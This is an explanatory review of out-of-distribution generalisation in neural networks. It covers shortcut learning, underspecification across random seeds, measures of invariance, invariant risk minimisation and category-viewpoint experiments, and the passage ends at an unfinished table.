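# Out-of-Distribution Generalisation and the Internal Structure of Neural Networks

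## Distribution shift and the rival explanations of robustness

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when its inputs come from a different source than its training data. Developers usually test a model by splitting one collection of data at random, training on most of it and scoring the model on the rest. Although the test inputs are new, they come from the same source as the training data, so they are in-distribution (ID) and the test does not measure OOD generalisation. A change from ID to OOD inputs is called a distribution shift, and a model is robust to a shift if it keeps most of its accuracy.

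Some neural networks are robust to distribution shift, but many are not, and two networks with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy can behave quite differently after a shift. One explanation attributes these differences to the variables and procedures that training has produced inside the network. Another attributes them to the training data and the range of inputs they cover.

### Kinds of shift

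A network that withstands one kind of shift may fail under another, so it matters which kind an experiment uses. Corruption degrades the image, with blur, pixelation or simulated snow, without changing the object or its label. Recombination presents familiar factors in new combinations. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) ask whether a network trained on one car model only from the front, and on another only from the side, can recognise the first car from the side. A change of visual style replaces photographs with sketches or paintings of the same things.

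New classes are a more drastic change. In experiments by Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, networks trained on one set of object classes are applied to another set with no classes in common. The old output layer has no labels for the new classes, so researchers train a new output layer and keep the rest of the network fixed. Finally, inputs can go beyond the training range, as when a model trained to add five-digit numbers has to add ten-digit ones. The training data then lie on only one side of the test inputs, rather than all around them as with recombination. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to hold outside the region of its training inputs.

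### Terms for the inside of a network

A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a given layer. For example, a photograph of a cow might become a list of 512 numbers in the layer just before the output. An activation or output is invariant to some aspect of the input if it stays the same when that aspect changes, as when a unit responds equally to a cow on grass and a cow on sand. Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category than to the others. Invariance is of little use without selectivity, because a unit that responds equally to every input is perfectly invariant but cannot help distinguish one category from another.

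A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. In a language model, one component may locate an earlier occurrence of the current word while another copies whatever followed it. Ablation means removing or flattening a component to see what the network can no longer do. If the model stops copying when a researcher switches off those two components, they probably mattered for copying. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's representations. If a probe can tell grass from sand using the 512 numbers, the layer contains information about the background, but the network may not use it.

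### A shortcut in numbers

Suppose a network must classify photographs of cows and camels, with equal numbers of each. The animal's shape matches the label in 90% of images, both before and after the shift. The background matches the label (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of training images but only 10% of images after the shift. Out of 1,000 training images, a rule based on shape gets 900 right and a rule based on background gets 950. After the shift, the shape rule still gets 900 right per 1,000, but the background rule gets only 100, compared with about 500 for guessing, because most animals now appear against the other animal's usual background.

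Using both cues does not improve accuracy. If they err independently, they conflict on 140 of the 1,000 training images, and the background is right on 95 of those while shape is right on 45. The most accurate rule in training is therefore to follow the background every time, and this rule also scores best on an ID test. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not after the shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers many real cases, including networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

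The Colored MNIST experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* has almost the same design. Handwritten digits fall into two classes, and the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three sets. Its colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Networks trained on grey versions of the same images reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

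### Equal scores, different rules

In the cow example, the wrong rule has the higher ID accuracy. If the background agreed with the label 90% of the time in training instead of 95%, ID accuracy would no longer distinguish the two rules. Both would score 90%, and so would a rule that tossed a coin whenever the cues conflicted. After the shift, the background rule would score 10%, the coin-tossing rule 50% and the other rule 90%.

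D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same ID accuracy. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Early case counts cannot distinguish the two, yet under the standard equations, the share of people infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second.

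The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The scores varied less under some other corruptions (the standard deviation for brightness was 0.3 points), but a copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) questions what a significant difference between single copies of two medical imaging models proves, if two copies of the same model trained with different seeds can also differ significantly.

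Language models give more striking cases. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ID test. The OOD test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, with chance at 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) takes up a result from Juneja and colleagues, who found that sorting the copies by OOD accuracy gave essentially the same groups as sorting them by where their weights lay. The better and worse copies were in separate basins, which are regions of low training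 error with higher error between them.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found an even cleaner split in small language models trained to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "the dog that can bark will run", where only the second produces "will the dog that can bark run?" Across 50 seeds, every model reached 100% accuracy on the ID test. OOD accuracy never stabilised in some runs, but in the rest it ended at either 0% or 100%.

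A preference for simple rules may not break such ties correctly, because the simplest rule that fits may be the shortcut, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out. Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain network to tell stars from moons in images where shape, size and position all predicted the answer, and it learned position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that in an underspecified task a model may score well OOD by accident, so one good OOD score does not show that it learned the intended rule.

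### Four accounts of robustness

ID accuracy may not determine which rule a network learns. The structure account holds that a network is robust because it has learned the right internal variables or algorithm. On this view, a robust cow classifier contains something that tracks the animal's shape regardless of the background.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give this account an ambitious mathematical form. They consider k concepts with two values each, hence 2^k combinations, and a linear output layer trained by gradient descent on some of them. They then impose three requirements:

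- the output layer can express every combination;
- training on any permitted subset of combinations gives correct answers on all of them;
- training on different permitted subsets gives the same probabilities.

The permitted subsets can be as small as k + 1 combinations, with one starting combination and k others that each change a single concept. These premises imply that every representation is a sum of one vector per concept, and that the directions for different concepts are at right angles. The representation of a brown cow is then a "brown" vector plus a "cow" vector, and changing the colour moves the representation in a direction that doesn't affect the animal.

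The theorem depends heavily on the last requirement, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. It establishes what structure a network must have if it generalises in this strong sense, but it does not show that the structure made any actual network robust. Uselis and colleagues find the geometry only partly present in pretrained vision models, though models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

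On the coverage account, a network is robust because its training data were varied enough to include or surround the new inputs. The cow classifier works on beaches because its training set had cows on beaches or in similar places. The best-known case is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its accuracy fell unusually little when it was tested on sketches and other renditions instead of photographs. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of this robustness and found that the main one was CLIP's more diverse training distribution. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) goes further and attributes CLIP's success on renditions largely to renditions in its training data. If that is right, much of what looked like OOD generalisation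 was ID generalisation.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define coverage precisely for inputs that are short sequences of symbols. If two fragments always lead to the same answer when they appear in the same context in the training data, a learner can treat them as interchangeable. An unseen input is covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training input, so coverage depends only on the data. In the simplest task, transformers (the network design behind most language models) stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, on uncovered inputs however long they were trained. On covered inputs, accuracy rose with the number of contexts that supported the swap. However, the answers came from random tables, so the training data gave no basis for predicting the answers to uncovered inputs. The result shows that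 coverage can fully explain generalisation in a task built this way, but leaves open how often natural tasks resemble it.

Chang and colleagues also found that interchangeable fragments had gathered into tight clusters inside the networks. This suggests a third account, in which varied data work by producing the right internal structure. Madan and colleagues had found early evidence for this. When they kept the number of images fixed but spread them over more pairings of object and viewpoint, ID accuracy fell and OOD accuracy rose. Higher OOD accuracy was associated with units that were selective for the object and invariant to the viewpoint, or selective for the viewpoint and invariant to the object.

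Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, also separate variety from quantity. Even with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on unseen ones. Adding more combinations did help. Once training included over three quarters of them, representations came close to the sum-of-vectors form and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most datasets. In the question-forming task of Qin and colleagues, the kind of variety mattered as well. Training on sentences with a clause embedded in the middle led models to the correct grammatical rule, while training on a wide range of sentence structures led them to settle on a rule, whether or not it was correct.

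Another possibility is that a fragile network has good features that its output layer fails to use. The cow classifier may represent shape well in its last layer while its output weights rely on grass. If so, retraining only the output layer would fix the problem with little compute. The 2025 experiments by Uselis and colleagues offer some support. When the training data was moderately varied, a linear probe could read the concepts from the representations with 100% accuracy, yet the networks' own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80%. But the researchers had trained the probe on examples of all the combinations, including those the network had never seen. They conclude that features must be readable and also arranged so that an output layer trained on a few combinations works on the rest, which makes this fourth account more like the first.

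### What would count as evidence for structure

The claim that structure explains robustness can mean three things, and experiments often test only the weakest.

The weakest evidence is a positive correlation, across many models, between some internal property and OOD accuracy. Chou and colleagues compared networks with nearly identical ID accuracy and found that geometric measures of their representations tracked accuracy on new classes much better than ID accuracy did. But varied training data could raise both the internal property and the OOD score without one causing the other, as the coverage account predicts.

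A stronger test is to change the property and check whether OOD behaviour changes with it. If certain units make the cow classifier robust, ablating them should reduce its accuracy more on beaches than on grass. An equal drop everywhere may only mean that the ablation damaged the network. Such interventions are hard to make precise. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours, that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several features may each seem to control the same behaviour.

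In the remaining test, a researcher measures the property and uses it to predict how the model will behave OOD before anyone checks. Chou and colleagues applied their geometric measures to 20 image-classifier designs, each available in an older version and a newer one with higher ID accuracy. Where the older version scored higher on these measures, it also did better on new classes. They compare such measures to cholesterol, which doctors used to predict heart disease before they understood the mechanism. The comparison also shows the test's limit, because a property can predict failure without causing it. Chang and colleagues predict failure using a boundary computed from the training data, without examining the network's internals. A correct prediction therefore favours the structure account only where the training data could not have yielded the same prediction.

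## Image classifiers: how invariance is measured and whether more of it helps

To test the structure account, researchers need an internal property they can measure, and for image classifiers they usually choose invariance. A network that responds to a cow in the same way when the cow is turned, moved or dimly lit should have less trouble with photographs of cows in those conditions. Some measures of invariance compare the activations of single units, while others use only the network's final predictions.

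### Invariance of single units

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, treated each unit as a detector that either fires or does not. A unit fires when its activation exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the unit fires on about 1% of random inputs. They then took the inputs that excite the unit most, transformed them slightly and counted how often it still fired. The unit's score is

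S = L / G

where L is the share of transformed inputs on which the unit fires and G is the share of random inputs on which it fires. With G at 0.01, a unit that fires on 60% of the transformed inputs scores 60, and the highest possible score is 100. Dividing by G prevents trivial units from scoring well. A unit that fires on everything has L = G = 1 and scores only 1.

The transformed versions of an image patch came from the same place in a video, up to five frames earlier or later, so footage of a turning object could be used to measure invariance to rotation in depth. In a two-layer convolutional network, the score for this kind of rotation rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. In networks without convolution, invariance rose only modestly over three layers, so depth alone did not produce much of it. All these networks had learned from unlabelled images. They developed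 invariance to movement, but none did well when Goodfellow and colleagues scored units by how much information they carried about object categories.

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, replaced the threshold with variances. They show a network several images, each in several transformed versions, and put one unit's activations in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. The normalised variance is

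NV = (average variance within rows) / (average variance within columns)

The numerator measures how much the unit's response changes when the same image is transformed, and the denominator measures how much it changes from one image to another. Suppose a unit responds to three rotated images as follows.

| | Upright | Turned 90° | Turned 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Camel | 4 | 5 | 6 |
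| Truck | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row has a variance of 1 and each column a variance of 16, so NV is 1/16, or about 0.06. The unit distinguishes the objects and hardly reacts to rotation. If the rows and columns were swapped, the unit would respond to the three versions of the cow with 8, 4 and 0, and NV would be 16. That unit would react strongly to rotation and hardly distinguish the objects. A unit that always responds with 5 has no variance across rows or columns, so the ratio is undefined. Quiroga and colleagues set it to 1 by convention, so that such a unit does not count as invariant.

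Variance works best when a unit's activations cluster around a single value. For units that respond strongly to some classes and barely to others, another version of the measure uses the average distance between all pairs of activations. The researcher can choose the distance function, and squared differences give essentially the same result as variances.

To check the measure, Quiroga and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on images of digits and everyday objects, using increasingly varied rotations, shifts or changes of scale. By this measure, networks trained on more varied transformations were more invariant, mostly in their last layers. The firing score often indicated less invariance instead. But this comparison may be unfair to the original score, because the researchers approximated its threshold and averaged over a whole set of inputs, whereas the original uses only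 the inputs that activate the unit most.

They also retrained each network 30 times from different random weights, and the average invariance of each layer hardly changed. If layer averages are as stable in large networks as in small ones, they are too coarse to explain why D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies differed so much on pixelated photographs.

### Effective invariance in 150 ImageNet models

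Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a measure that needs only a network's predictions. For an image and its transformed copy, effective invariance is

EI = √(p × pₜ) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise

where p is the network's confidence in its prediction for the original and pₜ its confidence for the copy. If a network labels a photograph "cow" with confidence 0.9 and the rotated copy "cow" with confidence 0.4, EI is √0.36, or 0.6. If it labels the copy "camel", EI is 0. A model's score is the average over a test set, and computing it doesn't require the correct labels.

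Confidence matters because a network often spreads its probability thinly over many classes on hard images, and two such flat predictions look alike even when their top classes differ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all the class probabilities, can therefore be low even when the top class has changed. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on ordinary test photographs (negative because a low divergence indicates high invariance) but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three OOD test sets. EI's correlation was between 0.91 and 0.93 on all four test sets.

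In their main study, Deng and colleagues tested 150 models trained to recognise the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Of these, 100 were trained on ImageNet alone, 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. The tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs and seven OOD sets, which included sketches, artistic renditions, blurred images and photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Deng and colleagues measured invariance by rotating the images in steps of 90 degrees and by removing their colour.

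More invariant models were more accurate on both ID and OOD images. For invariance to rotation, the correlation with accuracy was at least 0.84 on every test set. For invariance to loss of colour, it was 0.90 on the ordinary photographs and 0.94 on the renditions, where colours are often unusual. On two very hard sets, 83 of the models scored below 20%. The correlation there was still above 0.88, but in large part because of the models trained on extra data. Most models trained only on ImageNet had low accuracy and showed no clear trend.

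The relation also held for a single model across many corrupted test sets, with correlations above 0.9. EI can therefore indicate how well a model will do on new images before anyone has labelled them.

Deng and colleagues compared 14 ResNet-50 models trained with augmentation (altered copies of the same photographs) with three trained on more images. Both groups followed the general trend on ordinary photographs and renditions. On photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, the augmented models departed from the trend, while the models trained on more images stayed on it. More data therefore seemed more effective than augmentation. But only three models were trained on more images, their training method also differed from the others', and the test set that separated the two groups consisted of errors made by the same architecture. Deng and colleagues call the finding an initial observation.

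The main correlation is weaker evidence for the structure account than its size suggests. Part of it is arithmetic, because a model that classifies both versions of an image correctly must give the same answer for both. If it is right on 90% of the originals and 80% of the rotated copies, its answers agree on at least 70% of the images, regardless of its internal structure. The models also differed widely in ID accuracy, so high invariance may be just another sign of a better model. The coverage account could also explain the result, since large datasets contain objects in many orientations.

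Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers also tend to perform better when they are more invariant to small deformations. Convolutional networks acquired this invariance during training, but fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, became less invariant. Chou and colleagues' comparison avoids the problem of ID accuracy, but it concerns the geometry of representations rather than invariance to a chosen transformation.

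### What an invariance score can miss

EI can be high even when the invariance is useless. A classifier that always predicts "cow" with full confidence has a perfect EI of 1 but is right half the time on equal numbers of cows and camels. The two unit-level scores guard against this by dividing by the unit's response to other inputs. The specialisation score of Madan and colleagues does so by combining invariance with selectivity.

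Any score also covers only the transformations that someone chose to test. The cow classifier that relies on grass may get an excellent score for rotation, because rotating the photograph rotates the grass too and the answer stays the same, but it still fails when the cow is on a beach. Deng and colleagues add that networks designed to be invariant to rotation might not follow their trend, since such a network can score highly whether or not it recognises objects well.

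A transformation can also be too drastic to distinguish good models from bad ones. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that if a perturbation makes images unlike any the models were trained on, all models will give more or less random answers. They therefore blended pairs of training images from the same class and checked whether a network still classified the blends correctly. Their measures won a competition for predicting the gap between training and test accuracy, but the test data were ID.

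Finally, a network can have invariant outputs without invariant inner layers. Suppose one unit responds with 1 to upright cows and 0 to upside-down cows, another does the opposite, and the output adds the two. The output is 1 for both orientations, although neither unit is invariant. Nothing in this design suggests that the network would recognise a cow lying on its side. EI could not distinguish it from a network with one invariant cow detector unless the test included that third orientation. In simple layered networks, however, an invariant inner layer does guarantee invariant outputs, because once a layer responds identically to two inputs, every later layer must do so too.

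### Ignoring differences that matter

Information theory offers a reason to expect that good classifiers discard irrelevant detail. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as something that affects the image but carries no information about the label. They consider a representation z that keeps everything the image x reveals about the label y, and prove that for any nuisance n

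I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

where I is the mutual information, or how much one variable reveals about another. Distinguishing cows from camels takes one bit if both are equally common. A representation that holds five bits about the image can then hold at most four about the lighting, and one that holds a single bit can hold nothing about it. Compressing the representation therefore makes it more invariant.

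However, the result does not cover shortcuts. In the cow example, the background predicts the label in training, so by this definition it is not a nuisance. A representation that keeps all the information about the label must therefore keep the background. Compression removes what is irrelevant to the label in the training data, which may differ from what is irrelevant after a shift.

A network's predictions can also ignore too much of the image. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that they could run backwards. In the ImageNet version, 1,000 numbers in the last layer determine the prediction, and the many others have no effect on it. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second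 image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. Almost any visible content could be paired with any prediction in this way. The classifier was about as accurate as three common designs, with an error rate of 29.5% against their 24.7% to 30.4%. An approximate version of the method also worked on an ordinary ResNet.

A simpler task suggests that more data would not have solved the problem. The network had to distinguish points on a small sphere from points on a large one, in 100 dimensions. It did so with 100% accuracy, but a point could still move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the standard training loss, which encourages a network to predict the label but not to use every feature that bears on it. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from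 the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the label into the numbers that the network does use.

Some attempts to make networks more robust increase excessive invariance. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same when an image is altered by tiny changes chosen to fool the network. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers with this kind of robustness were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that altered the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked networks whose answers were mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under any small change. They made small changes that, according to human labellers,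 changed an image's class, so the networks' guaranteed answers were provably wrong.

Another way to study a network's invariances is to construct different inputs that produce nearly the same activations. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until its activations in a chosen layer nearly matched those of a natural image. The result is called a model metamer of that image. If the network's invariances match those of human vision, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object. People sorted metamers from ten image models into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers fairly well, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for the deepest layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The models still classified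 these metamers as accurately as the original images.

Metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other models. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network rather than required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by matching the activations of several networks at once. Late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, while those of groups of convolutional networks became recognisable. The judges in this study were other models, not people.

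According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), adversarial training helped most among the changes that Feather and colleagues tried, although it didn't close the gap with people. This does not necessarily contradict Tramèr and colleagues, because the tests differ. A metamer can be any possible image, whereas the attacks on robust networks made small changes to real ones. Adversarial training could make a network less likely to mistake noise for a cow but more likely to miss a small edit that changes the class. Some changes that made metamers more recognisable also did not improve standard measures of robustness, so more human-like invariance does not guarantee better OOD accuracy.

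### Training for invariance across environments

A stronger test of the structure account is to build more invariance into a network and see whether OOD accuracy rises. Augmentation does this for known transformations, but it also adds the transformed images to the training data, so any improvement could come from the network's structure or from the wider coverage of the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposed a method that needs no list of transformations. It uses training data from several environments, such as photographs from different farms, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Such a relation is more likely to reflect a cause than a coincidence of one environment, so it is more likely to hold in a new one.

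Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an image into a representation, w the output layer and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best output layer for Φ in every environment separately

Unlike the invariance in the earlier measures, this kind allows the activations to vary between environments, as long as the same output layer is the best at predicting the label from them in every environment.

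The Colored MNIST experiment shows why the condition excludes a shortcut. With the usual logistic loss, the best weight on a two-valued feature that agrees with the label with probability q is ln(q / (1 − q)). Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, so its best weight is 1.39 in the first and 2.20 in the second. No single weight is best in both, so a network that uses only colour fails the condition. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sets, so its best weight is 1.10 in each, and a network that uses only shape satisfies the condition.

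Finding the best output layer for every environment at each step would be too expensive, so the practical version fixes the output layer as a multiplier of 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero when changing the multiplier would not reduce the error, so the penalty is zero when 1 is the best multiplier in every environment. λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy. On Colored MNIST, this version reached 66.9% on the test set, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. A rule based on shape can reach at most 75%.

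The advantage did not carry over reliably to other data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that compares such methods with ordinary training. It contains seven image datasets, each with several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Each method trains on all environments but one and is tested on the one left out. When every method had the same network and the same opportunity for tuning, none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

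Tuning is a large part of the explanation. Choosing λ with held-out data from the training environments favours the shortcut, because the shortcut works there. When λ was chosen this way, most of the benefit of invariant risk minimisation disappeared, even on Colored MNIST. Labelled data from the test environment would lead to a better choice, but it isn't available in real applications.

Defenders of the approach can reply that DomainBed tested a weak implementation of a sound idea. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) showed that, even in very simple problems, the practical penalty can accept solutions that the full objective would reject, and that these can do worse in new environments than solutions found by ordinary training. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen et al., 2023) argues that the penalty and the ordinary loss pull the weights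 in conflicting directions, so training often ends in a poor compromise. On this view, the experiments provide little evidence about whether invariant features help, because the networks never learned them.

Another reply is that the datasets have too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyses a linear model in which the method reliably discards shortcuts only when there are more training environments than dimensions of shortcut features. Colored MNIST meets this condition, with two training environments and one shortcut. The DomainBed datasets have between three and six environments, including the one left out, and photographs can differ in far more ways than that. But if the method needs an environment for every way in which a shortcut can vary, it is limited to training data that are already quite varied, and the coverage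 account may then explain any success equally well.

### When a penalty removes only the shortcut

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, offer a theory of when such penalties remove a shortcut and leave useful features in place. They borrow from the physics of magnets, which lose their magnetisation completely above a critical temperature. In the theory, the strength of the penalty plays the role of temperature, and a feature's weight in the prediction plays that of magnetisation. For a simple model with one feature, the weight after training is

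β = max(0, a − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Here a is how strongly the feature predicts the label in training, and γ is how sensitive the feature is to the environment. The ordinary training settings determine μ, the strength of a general pressure towards small weights, and m, a constant that depends on the loss. λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of two kinds of penalty. Raising λ₂ reduces the numerator until the weight is exactly zero, whereas raising λ₄ only increases the denominator, so the weight shrinks but never reaches zero.

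Suppose that μ = 0.1 and m = 1, that background has a = 0.8 and γ = 1, and that shape has a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. Treating each feature separately gives these weights.

| | Background | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| λ₂ = 10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| λ₄ = 10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The network drops background once λ₂ exceeds 6.3 and drops shape at 24, so between these values it keeps only shape. If shape were a weaker predictor, or more sensitive to the environment, its threshold could fall below that of background. Any penalty strong enough to remove the background shortcut would then also remove shape, the useful feature.

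Different methods correspond to different terms in the formula. Some methods that match average features across environments behave like λ₂. Invariant risk minimisation behaves mainly like λ₄, but it also has further terms that can make a shortcut's weight change unevenly and then drop sharply as the penalty grows. Wang and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simple models and small neural networks, including some trained on digit images. OOD performance improved only when the penalty suppressed the shortcut and preserved the stable features. The penalties damaged stable features sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because chance differences between small samples look like real differences between environments.

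The theory assumes that the features are already identifiable and that training reaches a stable end point. It does not address how a network finds its features, whether the optimisation succeeds or how to choose the penalty, all of which are central to the dispute over DomainBed. But it makes the objection about too few environments more precise, because Wang and colleagues note that associations in a limited number of environments do not determine how sensitive each feature is without further assumptions. In one experiment, two features were each unstable, but their changes cancelled out when the network combined them. Penalising each feature separately destroyed this useful combination. Penalties that used the true joint sensitivities preserved it, but standard methods, which have to estimate those sensitivities from data, did not consistently preserve it.

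## Objects seen from new angles: selective and invariant neurons

Photographs from two farms can differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what a network should ignore. Viewing angle is easier to control, because researchers can choose which sides of which objects appear in the training images. They can then check whether individual neurons (the usual name for units in this work) respond to an object from every angle. Later experiments of this kind followed the design that Madan and colleagues used in 2020.

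### A grid of objects and viewpoints

Madan and colleagues sort their images into a square grid, with a row for each object category and a column for each viewpoint. Their Biased-Cars dataset has computer-generated street scenes showing five car models from five ranges of viewing angle between front and side, so its grid has 25 cells. Another has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions. Two simpler datasets show handwritten digits, with nine positions in place of viewpoints in one and nine sizes in the other.

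Before training, they set aside one cell in each row and each column as the OOD test. The training images come from some or all of the other cells, chosen so that every category and every viewpoint appears equally often. Only the combination of category and viewpoint is new in the test. All networks start from random weights, because pretraining on ordinary photographs could have included the held-out combinations.

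The number of training images stays the same however many cells they come from. For Biased-Cars it is 3,400, so a network trained on 10 cells gets 340 images of each combination, and one trained on 20 cells gets 170. Adding cells therefore makes the categories more varied but leaves fewer examples of each combination, which is why ID accuracy fell as accuracy on the held-out cells rose.

Training a network on more cells makes it more likely that one of them shows nearly the same view as a held-out cell, so Madan and colleagues ran a version that started with the viewpoints closest to the held-out ones and added more and more distant ones. OOD accuracy still rose. This is evidence against the narrowest form of the coverage account, in which a network succeeds only because it has trained on a neighbouring view. A broader form is still possible, since distant views also provide information about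 how cars look as they turn.

A similar trade-off appears in much larger datasets. *Every9D-22M* (2026) introduces a broad dataset for training models to estimate how an everyday object is oriented in a photograph. The model trained on it transferred best to other datasets. But models trained on a broader range of viewpoints did considerably worse on ImageNet3D, a benchmark where a bias towards the usual angles of photographs improves scores.

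### One network or two

The networks of Madan and colleagues had to identify both an object's category and its viewpoint. In the shared design, both tasks use the same convolutional layers and the network splits only at the end. In the separate design, each task has its own network. The shared design did as well or slightly better on ID images, as one would expect if related tasks help each other. The separate design did much better on held-out combinations of category and viewpoint, with five different convolutional architectures.

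Networks that split after one, two or three blocks of layers fell in between, and OOD accuracy declined steadily as the tasks shared more layers. The number of neurons does not explain the difference. Separate networks at a quarter of their normal width still beat a shared network at four times its normal width, although they had an eighth as many neurons.

Madan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two tasks require opposite invariances. A network should ignore viewpoint when naming the car's category and ignore category when naming the viewpoint. Shared layers have to preserve both kinds of information, but no single neuron can be both selective for category and invariant to it. In the last convolutional layer of the shared networks, about half the neurons were more selective for category and half for viewpoint. In the separate networks, every neuron was more selective for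 its own network's task.

### Scoring a neuron

To measure this division of labour, Madan and colleagues average a neuron's activation over the images in each cell of the grid and rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1. The category with the highest average is the neuron's preferred category. Let â be the neuron's average response to that category across all viewpoints, and ā its average response to all the other categories. For a neuron that responds mainly to category, the scores are

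selectivity: S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

invariance: I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response to the preferred category across viewpoints)

specialisation: Γ = √(S × I)

The formulas for a neuron that responds mainly to viewpoint are the same, but with category and viewpoint swapped. The two neurons below belong to a network that has to distinguish five cars seen from five viewpoints.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
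|---|---|---|
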